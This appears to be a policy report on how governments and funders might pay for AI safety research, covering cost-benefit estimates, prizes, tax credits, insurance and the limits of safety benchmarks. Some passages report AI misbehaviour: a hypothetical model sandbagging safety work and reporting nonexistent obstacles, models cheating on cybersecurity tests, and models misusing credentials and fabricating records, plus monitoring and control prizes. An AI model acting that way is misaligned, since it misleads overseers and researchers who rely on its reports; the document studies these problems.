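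The correction makes a life worth a tenth as much in the baseline calculation, so a risk ten times as large cancels it out. If the initial risk is 10% instead of 1%, optimal spending is again 15.8% of GDP a year. At a risk of 5%, optimal spending is 8.3%, and at risks below about 2.4%, it is zero. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that found median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though these were not confined to the next decade. The model can still support very high spending for someone who accepts those estimates, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1%.

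The shortcut that gave 1.8% needs the same correction. Spread over ten years, that is about 0.18% of GDP a year, or $50 billion for the United States. The result is still above zero at a 1% risk because the shortcut assumes that early spending is far more effective.

Suppose a country has spent $500 million on safety and is considering another $500 million. In the shortcut, doubling the spending cuts a 1% risk by about 0.007 percentage points, which is worth over $200 billion for 340 million Americans. In the full model, $500 million is so small relative to annual GDP that it removes almost none of the risk, and the benefit is about $200 million, less than the cost. Nobody has the data to tell which assumption is closer to the truth. Because present spending is small, the decision to double it depends much more on which assumption is used than on the value of a life.

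In slides titled *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper's simple approach to an important question but stressed the "huge uncertainty" about its inputs.

Jones's figure also covers more than research spending. Most of what people "spent" on Covid was economic activity they gave up, and a country could similarly reduce AI risk by delaying a profitable model. The calculation leaves open who should pay, but Jones raises the idea of taxing the specialised chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research, which Stanford GSB (2026) also reported. According to Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, Jones wrote the paper before going to work at Anthropic while on leave from Stanford.

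Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, without using Jones's model, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies much higher government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments should rely on that analysis rather than on arguments based on the vast number of future people, which could justify extreme sacrifices by those alive today.

### The break-even approach

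A break-even analysis calculates how much good a research programme must do to repay its cost, which avoids having to guess how well the research works. In March 2026 the research institute RAND applied this method to a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI. According to a summary on the debate website Society Speaks, RAND examined whether the investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

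If the United States values each life at $10 million, as Jones does, a $10 billion programme would repay its cost by saving 1,000 lives on average. The table shows how much the programme would have to reduce the chance of each disaster to break even if preventing that disaster were its only benefit. These figures are illustrative and are not RAND's results.

| Disaster | Loss | Reduction in probability that repays $10 billion |
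|---|---|---|
| Severe economic disruption | $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| National economic crisis | $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| One million American deaths | $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |
| Death of all 340 million Americans | $3,400 trillion | 0.0003 percentage points |

For someone who takes extinction seriously, a $10 billion research programme is therefore worth funding if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least about three in a million. In Jones's full model, with a 1% risk of extinction, the programme lowers the probability by only about one in a million, which is below that threshold. A slightly more optimistic guess about research would reverse the result, and the effects are too small for any experiment to show which guess is right.

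Smaller disasters are easier to reason about because some have happened. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life, as accidents are in other complex systems. Jackson cites earlier RAND work that described plausible incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars. A $10 billion programme would pay for itself by preventing ten $1 billion incidents, and researchers could at least compare the number of incidents with forecasts later.

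The programme could also pay for itself without preventing a disaster. If hospitals and banks adopted AI sooner because it was more reliable, and this raised US output by 0.035% for a single year, the gain would cover the $10 billion.

The same method suggests that current grants would need to reduce risk only slightly to justify their cost. Resolution's $160 million is equivalent to 16 lives at the government's rate, so the grant would repay its cost if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed a million people by 16 in a million.

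However, a programme that passes a break-even test may still be the wrong size. Suppose the $10 billion saved 3,000 lives on average, worth $30 billion. If the first $4 billion saved 2,800 of them, the government should not spend the other $6 billion, because it would save only 200 lives, worth $2 billion.

Money for AI safety research might also do more good elsewhere. Jackson argues that a country's advantage depends less on how companies develop AI models than on how people use them and how well society can withstand failures. A hospital that can keep working when its AI system fails is protected against many kinds of faults, including ones that safety researchers didn't anticipate.

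### Whether more money would buy more safety

Lack of money clearly holds back some research at the scale of the existing programmes. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries asked the Alignment Project for funding, and about one in 13 received it. AISI judged 101 proposals good enough for a full application and turned down 41 of them. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked for information from researchers interested in AI Forge.

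Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that charities cannot fill the gap and that the federal government should. It cites the effect of National Institutes of Health grants on patents.

The applications provide much less evidence about whether researchers could use billions. Funding all 101 shortlisted proposals at the average grant would have cost about £45 million. Funding all 800, including the weak ones, would have cost £360 million, or roughly $480 million, which is less than 5% of a $10 billion programme. Researchers might propose larger projects if they expected more money, but a programme of that size would still need to attract many people who do not work on AI safety today.

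Training AI safety researchers takes years, and meanwhile funders compete for the same experts. Suppose 100 researchers each cost $300,000 a year. If the budget doubled but funders could find only 20 more qualified people, they might bid salaries up until each researcher cost $500,000. Resolution says it pays well above academic and nonprofit rates but cannot match the shares that leading AI companies offer. Higher pay does more good if it draws mathematicians or physicists into the field than if it moves safety researchers between organisations.

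Researchers also need access to advanced models. A university can buy computing power, but no grant entitles it to inspect the internal workings of a model that a company keeps secret. AI Forge is meant to give universities access to leading models and the computing power to study them, and eight AI companies attended its planning workshop in January 2026. The Alignment Project offers computing credits and advice from AISI researchers. In both cases, the help the government arranges may be worth more to a research group than a larger grant.

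Governments also need their own experts. IFP, a US think tank, wants a federal team that can track AI progress and judge, for example, when a freely downloadable model becomes a biological danger. The same knowledge would help officials decide which projects to fund, and a large budget would be risky without it.

It is too early to judge the funded projects by their results. AISI's announcement describes what the 60 teams plan to do, and Resolution is only six months old. FAR.AI aims for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028. Resolution has said it would also count learning why alignment is hard as progress. This is sensible for a research group but makes it difficult for a funder to recognise failure.

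### Using AI to do the research

If AI systems can do safety research, funders could make up for the shortage of researchers by buying computing power. Resolution, which has built its plans on this idea, argues that leading models can now make real progress on theoretical problems, and that theory suits automation because there are better ways to check the answers. For instance, a computer can verify a mathematical proof, whereas a model that scores better on a safety test may only have learned to pass the test.

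This approach could go wrong if a model did worse work on safety research than on other tasks and its reports didn't reveal this. In a hypothetical case, a model might complete 30% of coding tasks when a team describes them as research on making AI more capable, but only 20% when the team describes the same tasks as safety research. A safety team would need 1.5 times as many attempts to complete the same number of tasks.

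The misleading results may matter more than the lost work. If the model abandoned a working solution and reported a nonexistent obstacle, a research group relying on the model could conclude that a promising method had failed and stop pursuing it. Checking proofs by computer would catch a false proof but would not reveal that a model had stopped searching for a valid one.

Comparing a model's results on matched tasks could help reveal such a problem. Funders of automated research could ask grantees to repeat a sample of tasks under a neutral description and report any difference in the results.

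More money may arrive before anyone resolves these questions. In July 2026 Resolution expected a large inflow of donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who would become rich when Anthropic went public, which it did that November. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution shows one way to handle such growth. Coefficient Giving will pay the last $52 million only if Resolution can hire people and use more computing power. A government could similarly start by funding good proposals that existing programmes have rejected, then raise the budget each year as long as it keeps finding more.

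## Reward schemes proposed for AI safety technology

Most public and charitable funding for AI safety research comes as grants, so the funder loses the money if the research fails. Economists, lawyers and members of the US Congress have proposed other ways to pay, including prizes, tax credits and compulsory insurance. The proposals differ mainly in who chooses the research and who pays when it fails.

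### ZEW's milestone programme

Rehse, Valet and Walter propose that the EU pay developers whose AI models reach set levels of safety. An EU body would publish a series of milestones, each with a reward fixed in advance, and a board of experts would advise it on the milestones, the tests and the size of the rewards. Firms, universities and other institutions could compete using any technical approach. The first developer whose model reached a milestone would collect the reward, and everyone could then compete for the next milestone, which would be harder and have a larger reward.

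One proposed safety measure is factual accuracy, meaning how rarely a model makes false statements when a user has asked for correct ones. A developer could pass this test with a model that hardly answers anything, so each milestone also needs a minimum level of usefulness. Suppose a milestone allows false statements in at most 1% of answers and requires the model to win at least 45% of blind comparisons with the best model on the market. A model that refuses nine in ten questions might meet the limit on false statements, but it would lose nearly every comparison.

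To measure usefulness, the economists suggest public contests like Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. To measure safety, they suggest red teaming, in which some testers try to make the model misbehave and others judge whether they succeeded. They expect the combined results of many testers to be hard to game, unlike a narrow test. If a test only counted forbidden words, for example, a developer could train the model to avoid those words without stopping it from giving harmful advice.

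If only the first developer to succeed is paid, the reward must be much larger than the cost of one project to attract several developers. If four equally capable developers would each have to spend €10 million, each has a one-in-four chance of winning, so all four will enter only if the reward exceeds €40 million. The extra cost may be worthwhile if they try different ideas, but much less so if they all try the same one. Each developer also has a reason to keep partial results secret until somebody wins.

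The EU could require competitors to release their models as open source, so that others could use the safety techniques, and it could admit only institutions based in the EU. Rehse, Valet and Walter would add such conditions only if they didn't weaken the incentives, but both easily could. A company whose model earns billions won't give it away for €50 million, and most leading developers are based outside the EU. If the winner had to publish its method but not its model, it would give up less, and outsiders wouldn't get model weights from which they could strip the safeguards. Without any sharing condition, the EU would gain access to one safer model, and rivals might learn only that the milestone was achievable.

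Firms could still decline to use a published method. In the three-firm example, each firm loses €10 million by adopting the safety method, and a prize for the inventor does not change that.

### Asking developers how large the reward should be

The EU body would not know what reward would persuade developers to compete, and developers have a reason to exaggerate how much they need. The ZEW economists suggest using choice-matching, a survey method that Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues describe in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*. It pairs a question whose honest answer nobody can check with a second question that affects what the respondent receives. People who honestly agree on the first question should tend to answer the second alike. What a respondent receives also depends partly on the second answers of those who gave the same first answer, so respondents do best by answering the first question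 honestly.

In the ZEW plan, the EU body announces its funding and asks developers to register, since only registered developers can win the next reward. It asks a random selection of them for the smallest reward that would make them try to reach the milestone first. It also asks how much they would pay for a batch of AI chips. It offers each developer the chips on terms that depend on what a developer with a similar minimum reward would pay. Finally, it uses the stated minimums to set the reward.

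Suppose, with invented figures, that four developers take part.

| Developer | Smallest reward it needs | Value of the chips to it |
|---|---|---|
| A | €20 million | €2 million |
| B | €25 million | €2 million |
| C | €50 million | €4 million |
| D | €55 million | €4 million |

The organiser wants two serious competitors, so it will set the reward at the second-lowest answer, which is €25 million if everyone is honest. It sorts the answers into two brackets, below €40 million and €40 million or more, and matches each developer with another in the same bracket. The basic method of Cvitanić and colleagues requires at least two more respondents than possible answers, so four developers allow only two brackets. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (Zawojska and Krawczyk, 2026) also sorts open-ended amounts into brackets.

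To sell the chips, the organiser draws a price at random between zero and €6 million. It then tosses a coin to choose between the value the developer stated and the value its match stated. If the price is below the chosen value, the developer buys the chips at that price.

If B is honest, its match is A, and the value that applies is €2 million either way. B then buys one time in three, paying an average of €1 million for chips worth €2 million to it, so its expected gain is about €333,000. If B claims to need €50 million, its match is C or D. When the coin picks the match's value of €4 million, B buys two times in three at an average price of €2 million and gains nothing on average. Exaggerating therefore halves B's expected gain, a loss of about €167,000. Understating its minimum would cost C the same amount, because C would miss some purchases it wanted.

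Rehse, Valet and Walter describe a simpler sale, in which each developer buys the chips at its match's stated value. This discourages developers from exaggerating but gives them a reason to understate. If C were honest, it would pay €4 million for chips worth €4 million to it, but it would pay only €2 million if it claimed a small minimum reward. Drawing the price at random removes the incentive to understate.

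Chips may also be the wrong thing to sell, because developers can trade them elsewhere. If C can buy the same chips for €3 million, it won't offer €4 million, and if A can resell them for €3 million, they are worth that much to A too. All four developers would then give the same value, and the matching would no longer penalise anyone. The economists' alternative, data that developers cannot get elsewhere, avoids this problem if developers who need larger rewards also value the data more.

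A more basic difficulty is that the proof by Cvitanić and colleagues covers people whose only payoff comes from the survey, whereas developers also care about how the organiser uses their answers. In the example, if B claimed €50 million, the reward would rise to €50 million and C would compete too. B's chance of winning would fall from a half to a third, but its expected prize would rise from €12.5 million to about €16.7 million. That gain of €4.2 million is 25 times what B would lose on the chips. B would do even better by claiming €39 million, because it would stay in the lower bracket, keep A as its match and lose nothing.

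The organiser could calculate each developer's possible reward using only the other developers' answers, so that no developer could raise its own reward through its answer. A developer might then understate the minimum reward it would accept in order to reduce its rivals' rewards. With dozens of respondents, each answer would have little effect on the result and the brackets could be narrower, but few organisations can build a competitive model.

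Collusion would do more damage. If all four developers claimed €100 million, the lower bracket would be empty. Cvitanić and colleagues' scheme pays respondents nothing when there is an answer that nobody chooses, so the organiser would cancel the sales. The four developers would together give up expected gains of about €3.3 million and raise the reward by €75 million. A secret maximum reward would limit the loss.

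A participant who misunderstands the scheme could push the reward too low. Suppose D thinks the lowest bidder wins a contract, and so answers €22 million. The second-lowest answer is now €22 million, and only A would really compete for that reward.

Rehse, Valet and Walter acknowledge the risks of collusion and misunderstanding. They want only a rough estimate, and would rather set a reward too high than too low. Field evidence for choice-matching is limited. Zawojska and Krawczyk asked people how much extra tax they would pay each year, for five years, for solar panels in Warsaw's public spaces. Respondents gave significantly higher amounts under choice-matching than in an ordinary survey. But nobody can check which answers were closer to the truth, and the respondents had far less at stake than an AI developer would.

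### Tax credits for companies and their customers

A tax credit avoids the need to set a prize. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% credit for developers that spend money on any of eight kinds of research, including alignment and security as well as data privacy, fairness and how people work with AI. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions where security required them) and maintain a public plan for managing the risks of more capable models. The US Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

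Eligibility for the credit depends on the previous year's spending, but Haykel's example in *AI Security Tax Incentives* applies the 25% to a company's whole spending, not only the increase. The fictional company spends $40 million and gets a credit of $10 million. If it had spent $38 million the year before, the government would pay $10 million for $2 million of extra research. A credit on the increase alone would cost $500,000.

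The credit also rewards companies for increasing spending steadily rather than spending when research needs it, because they get no credit in any year when spending does not grow. Suppose the company plans to spend $140 million over three years, after the year in which it spent $38 million. If it spends $45 million, $47 million and $48 million, it collects $35 million in credits. If it instead spends $40 million, $60 million and $40 million because of one large experiment in the second year, it collects $25 million, because it gets nothing in the third year. A company might therefore spread out an urgent experiment to protect its credit.

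Haykel also calls the $10 million "tax-exempt", but an exemption would be a much weaker incentive than a credit. A $10 million credit cuts a company's tax bill by $10 million, whereas exempting $10 million of income at the federal corporate rate of 21% saves only $2.1 million, or about 5% of the research spending. For developers that make losses and owe no tax, Haykel suggests paying the credit in cash or letting them sell it.

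Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader tax plan. They estimate that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on capability than on safety. The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed a draft, describes four parts of the plan. Companies would get credits, faster deductions or subsidies for verifiable spending, such as tests of whether a model resists attacks. Customers would get a credit for buying AI systems that meet recognised safety standards. Companies whose systems caused foreseeable harm would pay a surcharge and return earlier tax benefits. That money would fund independent safety research and better tests.

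The customer credit could be a much stronger incentive than the research credit. In Arbel's example, customers receive a 10% credit for using certified models. If a provider sold $5 billion of eligible services a year, certification would save its customers $500 million, and an uncertified rival would have to cut its prices by 10% to compete. Foreign developers would have the same reason to qualify, just as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to meet American energy-efficiency standards. Unlike a prize for inventors, the credit would also pay for adoption. But if every leading model qualified easily, the state would pay 10% of every customer's bill and get no extra safety. Arbel would start with common-sense certification criteria and update them once or twice a year.

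The surcharge makes the plan harder to pass. Axios reported in March 2025 that lawmakers would probably find financial incentives more acceptable than new rules. That argument supports a credit but not a tax on unsafe AI. Narotzki also warns that companies could lobby against the penalties or move to countries with weaker rules.

### Whether companies would relabel other work

Arbel considers the most serious objection to subsidising safety research to be that it is hard to distinguish from capability work. For example, a company might spend $200 million on making its coding agent follow instructions more reliably and report half of that as alignment research. With a 25% subsidy, it would collect $25 million without changing anything it does.

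Arbel replies that companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to move a modest safety subsidy into capability work would be irrational, especially given the risk to a company's reputation. This is a fair answer to the worry that a credit would speed up capability research, but not to the worry that the state would pay for nothing, because the company in the example moves no money and only fills in a form. The condition that spending must grow would prevent this only if officials applied the same definition to the previous year's spending.

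The duty to publish is a better defence. To claim credit for $100 million of work on its coding agent, the company would have to publish findings that its rivals could use, and it might decide that $25 million was not enough to justify doing so. Allowing generous redactions would weaken this defence.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also require audits and formal attestations. According to Narotzki, they accept that measures of safety spending are immature, but argue that waiting for perfect ones would favour capability work. They would start with broad categories that officials can verify, then refine them later. Tax officials may lack the expertise to judge the claims and would need help from technical agencies.

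Even if companies claim a tax credit honestly, it may do little to shift scarce computing power to safety research. Arbel argues that a credit can change how a rich company spends its next dollar, as the orphan drug credit did, and cites the OpenAI safety team that received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power instead of the promised 20%. But suppose a safety team wants computing time that costs $20 million, and a 25% credit lowers the cost to $15 million. If a product team could earn $60 million with the same chips, the research director will probably still give them to the product team.

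### Prizes before the US Congress

The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (S. 3336) would require the U.S. Department of Homeland Security to start at least two prize competitions within 270 days of becoming law. One would reward progress in interpretability, and the other would reward capable models that resist attacks in at least one high-risk use. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill in December 2025.

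The bill leaves most of the design to the department, which could divide each competition into phases and hire an outside organisation to run it. Officials could judge resistance to attack fairly objectively by letting testers attack each model. Judging interpretability would depend more on opinion, because the criteria must cover how broadly a submission's principles apply, its practical value in high-risk uses and how likely it is to create standards. The bill does not require winners to publish their methods, and it gives no one a reason to adopt them.

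It authorises $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, about a third of what DARPA paid out in the AI Cyber Challenge. If the department divided the money equally, each competition would have $5 million, which would also have to cover the cost of running it. That could attract university groups but would hardly influence a leading developer's budget. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

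The Senate bill is still in committee with no recorded activity, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*. Representative August Pfluger introduced a companion bill in the House at the end of September 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

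Another bill, the AI Grand Challenges Act, would have the National Science Foundation run prizes of at least $1 million each. Most would reward uses of AI in fields such as health and energy, but some would address problems with AI itself, such as the difficulty of explaining its decisions. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI*, the money would come from other agencies, companies, charities and state or local governments. An earlier version failed in 2024.

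### Which safety problems suit a prize

Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that a prize works best when nobody can predict who will succeed and anyone can easily verify a solution. By that test, the most promising target is compute verification, or checking what a data centre's chips are doing. One example is a device that lets a data centre run finished AI models but not train new ones. Countries that agreed to limit AI training could use it to check one another's compliance. A funder could specify the device's cost and performance, then offer a prize for a working prototype or promise to buy a set number.

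AI control, which tries to use powerful models safely even if they cannot be trusted, also has some testable problems. Researchers could train a strong model to misbehave and ask teams to build a supervisor from a weaker one. The prize would go to a team whose supervisor caught, for example, 95% of the harmful actions within a fixed computing budget. In interpretability, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding a trigger hidden in a model. Delaney warns that interpretability changes so quickly that a prize for one approach could be out of date within a year.

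Delaney doubts that anyone can specify in detail what would count as a solution to alignment. A model could pass the funder's tests and still behave badly in situations the tests didn't cover. One alternative is a prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, that is paid only if a varied panel of safety researchers agrees with high certainty that someone has solved alignment.

Having a panel judge the prize makes it less valuable to researchers, because they must guess how the panel will decide. If a team has a 1% chance of solving alignment and a 50% chance of then convincing the panel, a $1 billion prize has an expected value of $5 million to the team. Delaney thinks one large final prize would not be the best approach, because progress will probably come through many smaller improvements. Regular awards for the best papers would recognise these improvements, but judging the papers would take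 experts' time.

Prizes also discourage teams from sharing early results, and some researchers cannot afford years of unpaid work. Delaney suggests smaller payments for partial results, or even for promising failures, provided teams share what they learned. Adding some advance funding to prizes would help researchers who lack money.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* similarly recommends quick grants for basic research, and purchase commitments for projects where the government can define clear technical milestones, such as secure computing clusters for training large models.

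### Insurance that pays for research

A government could also make developers fund research jointly by requiring them to buy insurance. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes this in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Only the few most advanced developers would need the insurance, and it would cover only named catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each policy would have a payout limit of $2 billion or more. A developer could not buy the insurance from a subsidiary that insures only that developer, because that would leave its incentives unchanged.

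Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to write policies much above $500 million. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers didn't form one, governments would make the insurance industry set up a joint insurer.

A single insurer for all the leading developers has a reason to pay for research that prevents claims, because no rival insurer can take its customers after it has paid. Suppose the three firms in the example are liable for all the harm they cause, and one mutual covers their losses. No firm would pay for the research alone, but the mutual's members would make a net gain of €60 million by paying for it together. The mutual could also make adopting the technology a condition of cover.

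The insurer has no financial incentive to prevent damage beyond the policy limit. If a disaster caused $100 billion of damage, an insurer with a $2 billion limit would pay 2% of it. Negligence law may also weaken the insurer's incentive to support new safety methods. Under that law, a developer usually escapes liability if its precautions match the industry's normal practice. A new safety method might raise that standard and expose the insurer's other customers to more claims. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was careless.

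Critics doubt that insurers can price such unfamiliar risks. Trout agrees that this is difficult but notes that a government regulator would face the same problem, and that a mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members. Insurance also does not guarantee safety. American nuclear plant operators had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, although the industry later built a stronger system around a mutual insurer and an inspection body.

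Trout still writes that "public grants remain essential". An insurer may pay for better tests of dangerous capabilities, or better ways to control untrustworthy models, because those could reduce claims on its customers' current products. It has little reason to fund a speculative new way of building AI that nobody sells yet, so if safety requires such a breakthrough, somebody else has to pay for it.

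### Government purchasing, licences and medals

Governments can also reward safety when they buy AI. Arbel suggests an "AI Safety Charter", under which companies that show leadership in safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research.

An agency could apply the purchasing priority by taking 10% off certified bids before comparing prices. A certified bid of $108 million would count as $97.2 million and beat an uncertified bid of $100 million, so the government would pay $8 million more. The reward matters only to companies that want government contracts, but if they sell the same model to everyone, private customers benefit too. As with the customer credit, the result depends on what the certificate measures.

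None of this requires the inventor to share a method. Arbel suggests patents whose owners must license them to everyone on fair terms for a modest fee. As in the three-firm example, such fees would work only if firms also paid for the harm they cause. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a research consortium in which companies supply models and computing power, the government pays for staff, and companies keep the commercial rights to the results. As an alternative, it proposes a patent pool, which gives companies access to many patents through a single agreement.

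Arbel would also award a presidential medal to perhaps three organisations a year, if they publish some of their safety practices or tools. The medal is modelled on the Baldrige Award for quality, which carries no cash prize. One official estimate put the Baldrige Award's benefits at about 820 times its costs. Arbel also cites a US workplace safety scheme whose members have about half the usual injury rate for their industries. Safer workplaces may be more likely to join, so the lower rate does not show how much the scheme achieved. A medal costs so little that even a small effect could justify it, but it would not pay for a large research project.

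### How the designs compare

The table assumes that each scheme works as its designers intend.

| Design | Cost to the state | Who pays if the research fails | Are results shared? | Do other developers adopt the method without a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU milestone prizes | The full reward, but only after success | Developers | Only if the EU requires it | Only if adoption pays for itself |
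| 25% research credit | A quarter of qualifying spending, whatever the result | Company 75%, state 25% | Yes, apart from redactions | Only if adoption pays for itself |
| 10% credit for customers of certified models | A tenth of certified sales | Developers | Not required | Yes, if certification requires it and costs less than the credit is worth |
| S. 3336 prizes | Up to $10 million over five years | Mostly competitors | Not required | Only if adoption pays for itself |
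| Commitment to buy verification devices | The agreed price, if the devices work | Inventors | Not required | Only as far as the buyer pays for installation |
| Catastrophe insurance mandate | Mainly supervision | The insurer, and developers through premiums | Probably among insured developers | Yes, if the insurer demands it, but the insurance itself is compulsory |
| Preference in government purchasing | Higher prices on some contracts | Developers | Not required | Mainly among companies that want government contracts |

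## Whether safety can be measured well enough to require it or pay for it

A milestone prize, a tax credit for certified models and a legal limit on risk all depend on a test that safer models pass and more dangerous ones fail. Researchers have many candidate tests, most of them benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It is less clear whether a higher score means a safer model.

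### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are safer or simply more capable. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and combined them into one capability score per model. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

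Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly probably measures much the same thing. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
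| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It shows little bias towards stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get past its safety rules | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

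Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a company can raise its scores on them by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

This raises a doubt about the milestone programme that Rehse, Valet and Walter propose, because they use factual accuracy as their example of a safety measure. TruthfulQA is only one test of accuracy, but a prize based on it would have paid for improvements that companies were already making to attract customers. Accuracy still matters for safety, since a model that gives fewer wrong medical answers harms fewer patients, but the correlation suggests that the public need not pay for it. The case for public money is stronger for the measures at the bottom of the table, where models scored worse as they became more capable.

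The choice of scoring formula can decide what a benchmark measures. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that is right with frequency p and always states confidence c, it equals

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The (p − c)² term is the calibration error, while the p(1 − p) term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence has no calibration error and scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but reports 99% confidence scores about 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better. Ren and colleagues found that rankings by Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. A prize based on the Brier score would therefore mostly reward accuracy.

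These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and what a benchmark measures can change. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that image-recognition models find hard to classify. It may once have measured something distinct from ordinary accuracy, but by 2024 the correlation between the two was 97.9%. A regulator could choose a good safety benchmark and find a few years later that it measures capability.

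Later evidence supports the finding that resistance to attack does not improve automatically. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a system card in which OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 models, its most capable yet for cybersecurity, had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and that it had changed which requests they refuse. Cheating is also largely separate from capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes an AISI study in which five models broke the rules of cybersecurity tests in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. More capable models did not clearly cheat more, and AISI attributed much of the difference to how companies had trained them. AISI regards the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

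### Turning the AI Act into benchmarks

In *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues tried to turn the AI Act's requirements into numbers. For each of the Act's ethical principles and related duties, they looked for a measurable property of language models and chose existing benchmarks for it. They then ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models.

They could not translate several requirements. They found no technical requirement for human oversight that applies to the model itself, because oversight depends on the whole system and the people running it. Corrigibility, which here means how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results, had no clear technical definition and no benchmark. For explainability, they knew of no adequate tool for explaining a language model's answers or for scoring the explanations. For interpretability, they used calibration instead,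 which shows whether a model's confidence can be trusted but not how the model reached an answer.

Those gaps mostly concern the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in education, rather than the duties on general-purpose models. For models with systemic risk, Guldimann and colleagues measured whether answers stayed consistent when the wording changed and whether the model resisted two sets of written attacks. They had no benchmark for loss of control or help with biological weapons, two risks that the Code of Practice later listed for companies to assess.

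Some benchmarks existed but could not distinguish between models. Every model got full marks for protecting personal data, because the researchers could not see the training data and had to guess whose details to look for. Every model got zero for marking its text as AI-generated, because none had a built-in watermark. A legal threshold on either benchmark would have given every model the same result.

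Averaging the results hid large differences. GPT-4 Turbo had the best overall score, 0.84, and the weakest models had 0.72. But on technical robustness and safety, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.83 and Mistral-7B only 0.40. All 12 models would have met a legal minimum of 0.70 for the overall score.

Guldimann and colleagues could not say what score would count as compliance, because no official standard existed. They concluded that none of the models fully complied with the Act, mainly because companies disclosed too little about training. Inadequate disclosure was much easier to establish than unsafe behaviour. They expected the Act to push researchers to develop better benchmarks, which would make measurement one of the technologies that regulation brings about.

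### Goodhart's law and ZEW's division of testing roles

Even a good measure can stop working once money or market access depends on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The forbidden-word test that Rehse, Valet and Walter warn against is an example. If 80% of a model's harmful answers contain a listed word, counting those words is a reasonable way to estimate harm. But once a prize depends on the count, developers have a reason to train models to use synonyms, and the count may fall by 90% with no change in harm.

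ZEW's remedy is to divide the testing among separate parties. An organiser designs the test and sets the payments, testers try to make the model fail, and validators judge their attempts. The developer supplies the model but does not judge it. If testers earned €1,000 for each confirmed failure, they would have good reason to try synonyms, other languages and anything else the developer had overlooked. Validators paid a fixed fee would gain nothing by accepting exaggerated claims.

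Validators who are formally separate from developers may not stay independent. Few people can test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for the developers or hope to. A developer could weaken their motivation by offering them well-paid consulting work, without breaking any rule. Validators also need to know the right answer. Most people can recognise an insult, but it takes a specialist to judge whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work, and the specialist cannot safely try them.

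The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Twenty testers might find nothing in a week, while 200 testers find ten serious failures in a month. A milestone therefore has to specify the amount of testing, and passing is weak evidence of safety against attackers who spend longer. AI systems could make heavy testing cheaper. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. OpenAI currently runs these audits on its own models, so an outside body would need similar access to copy them.

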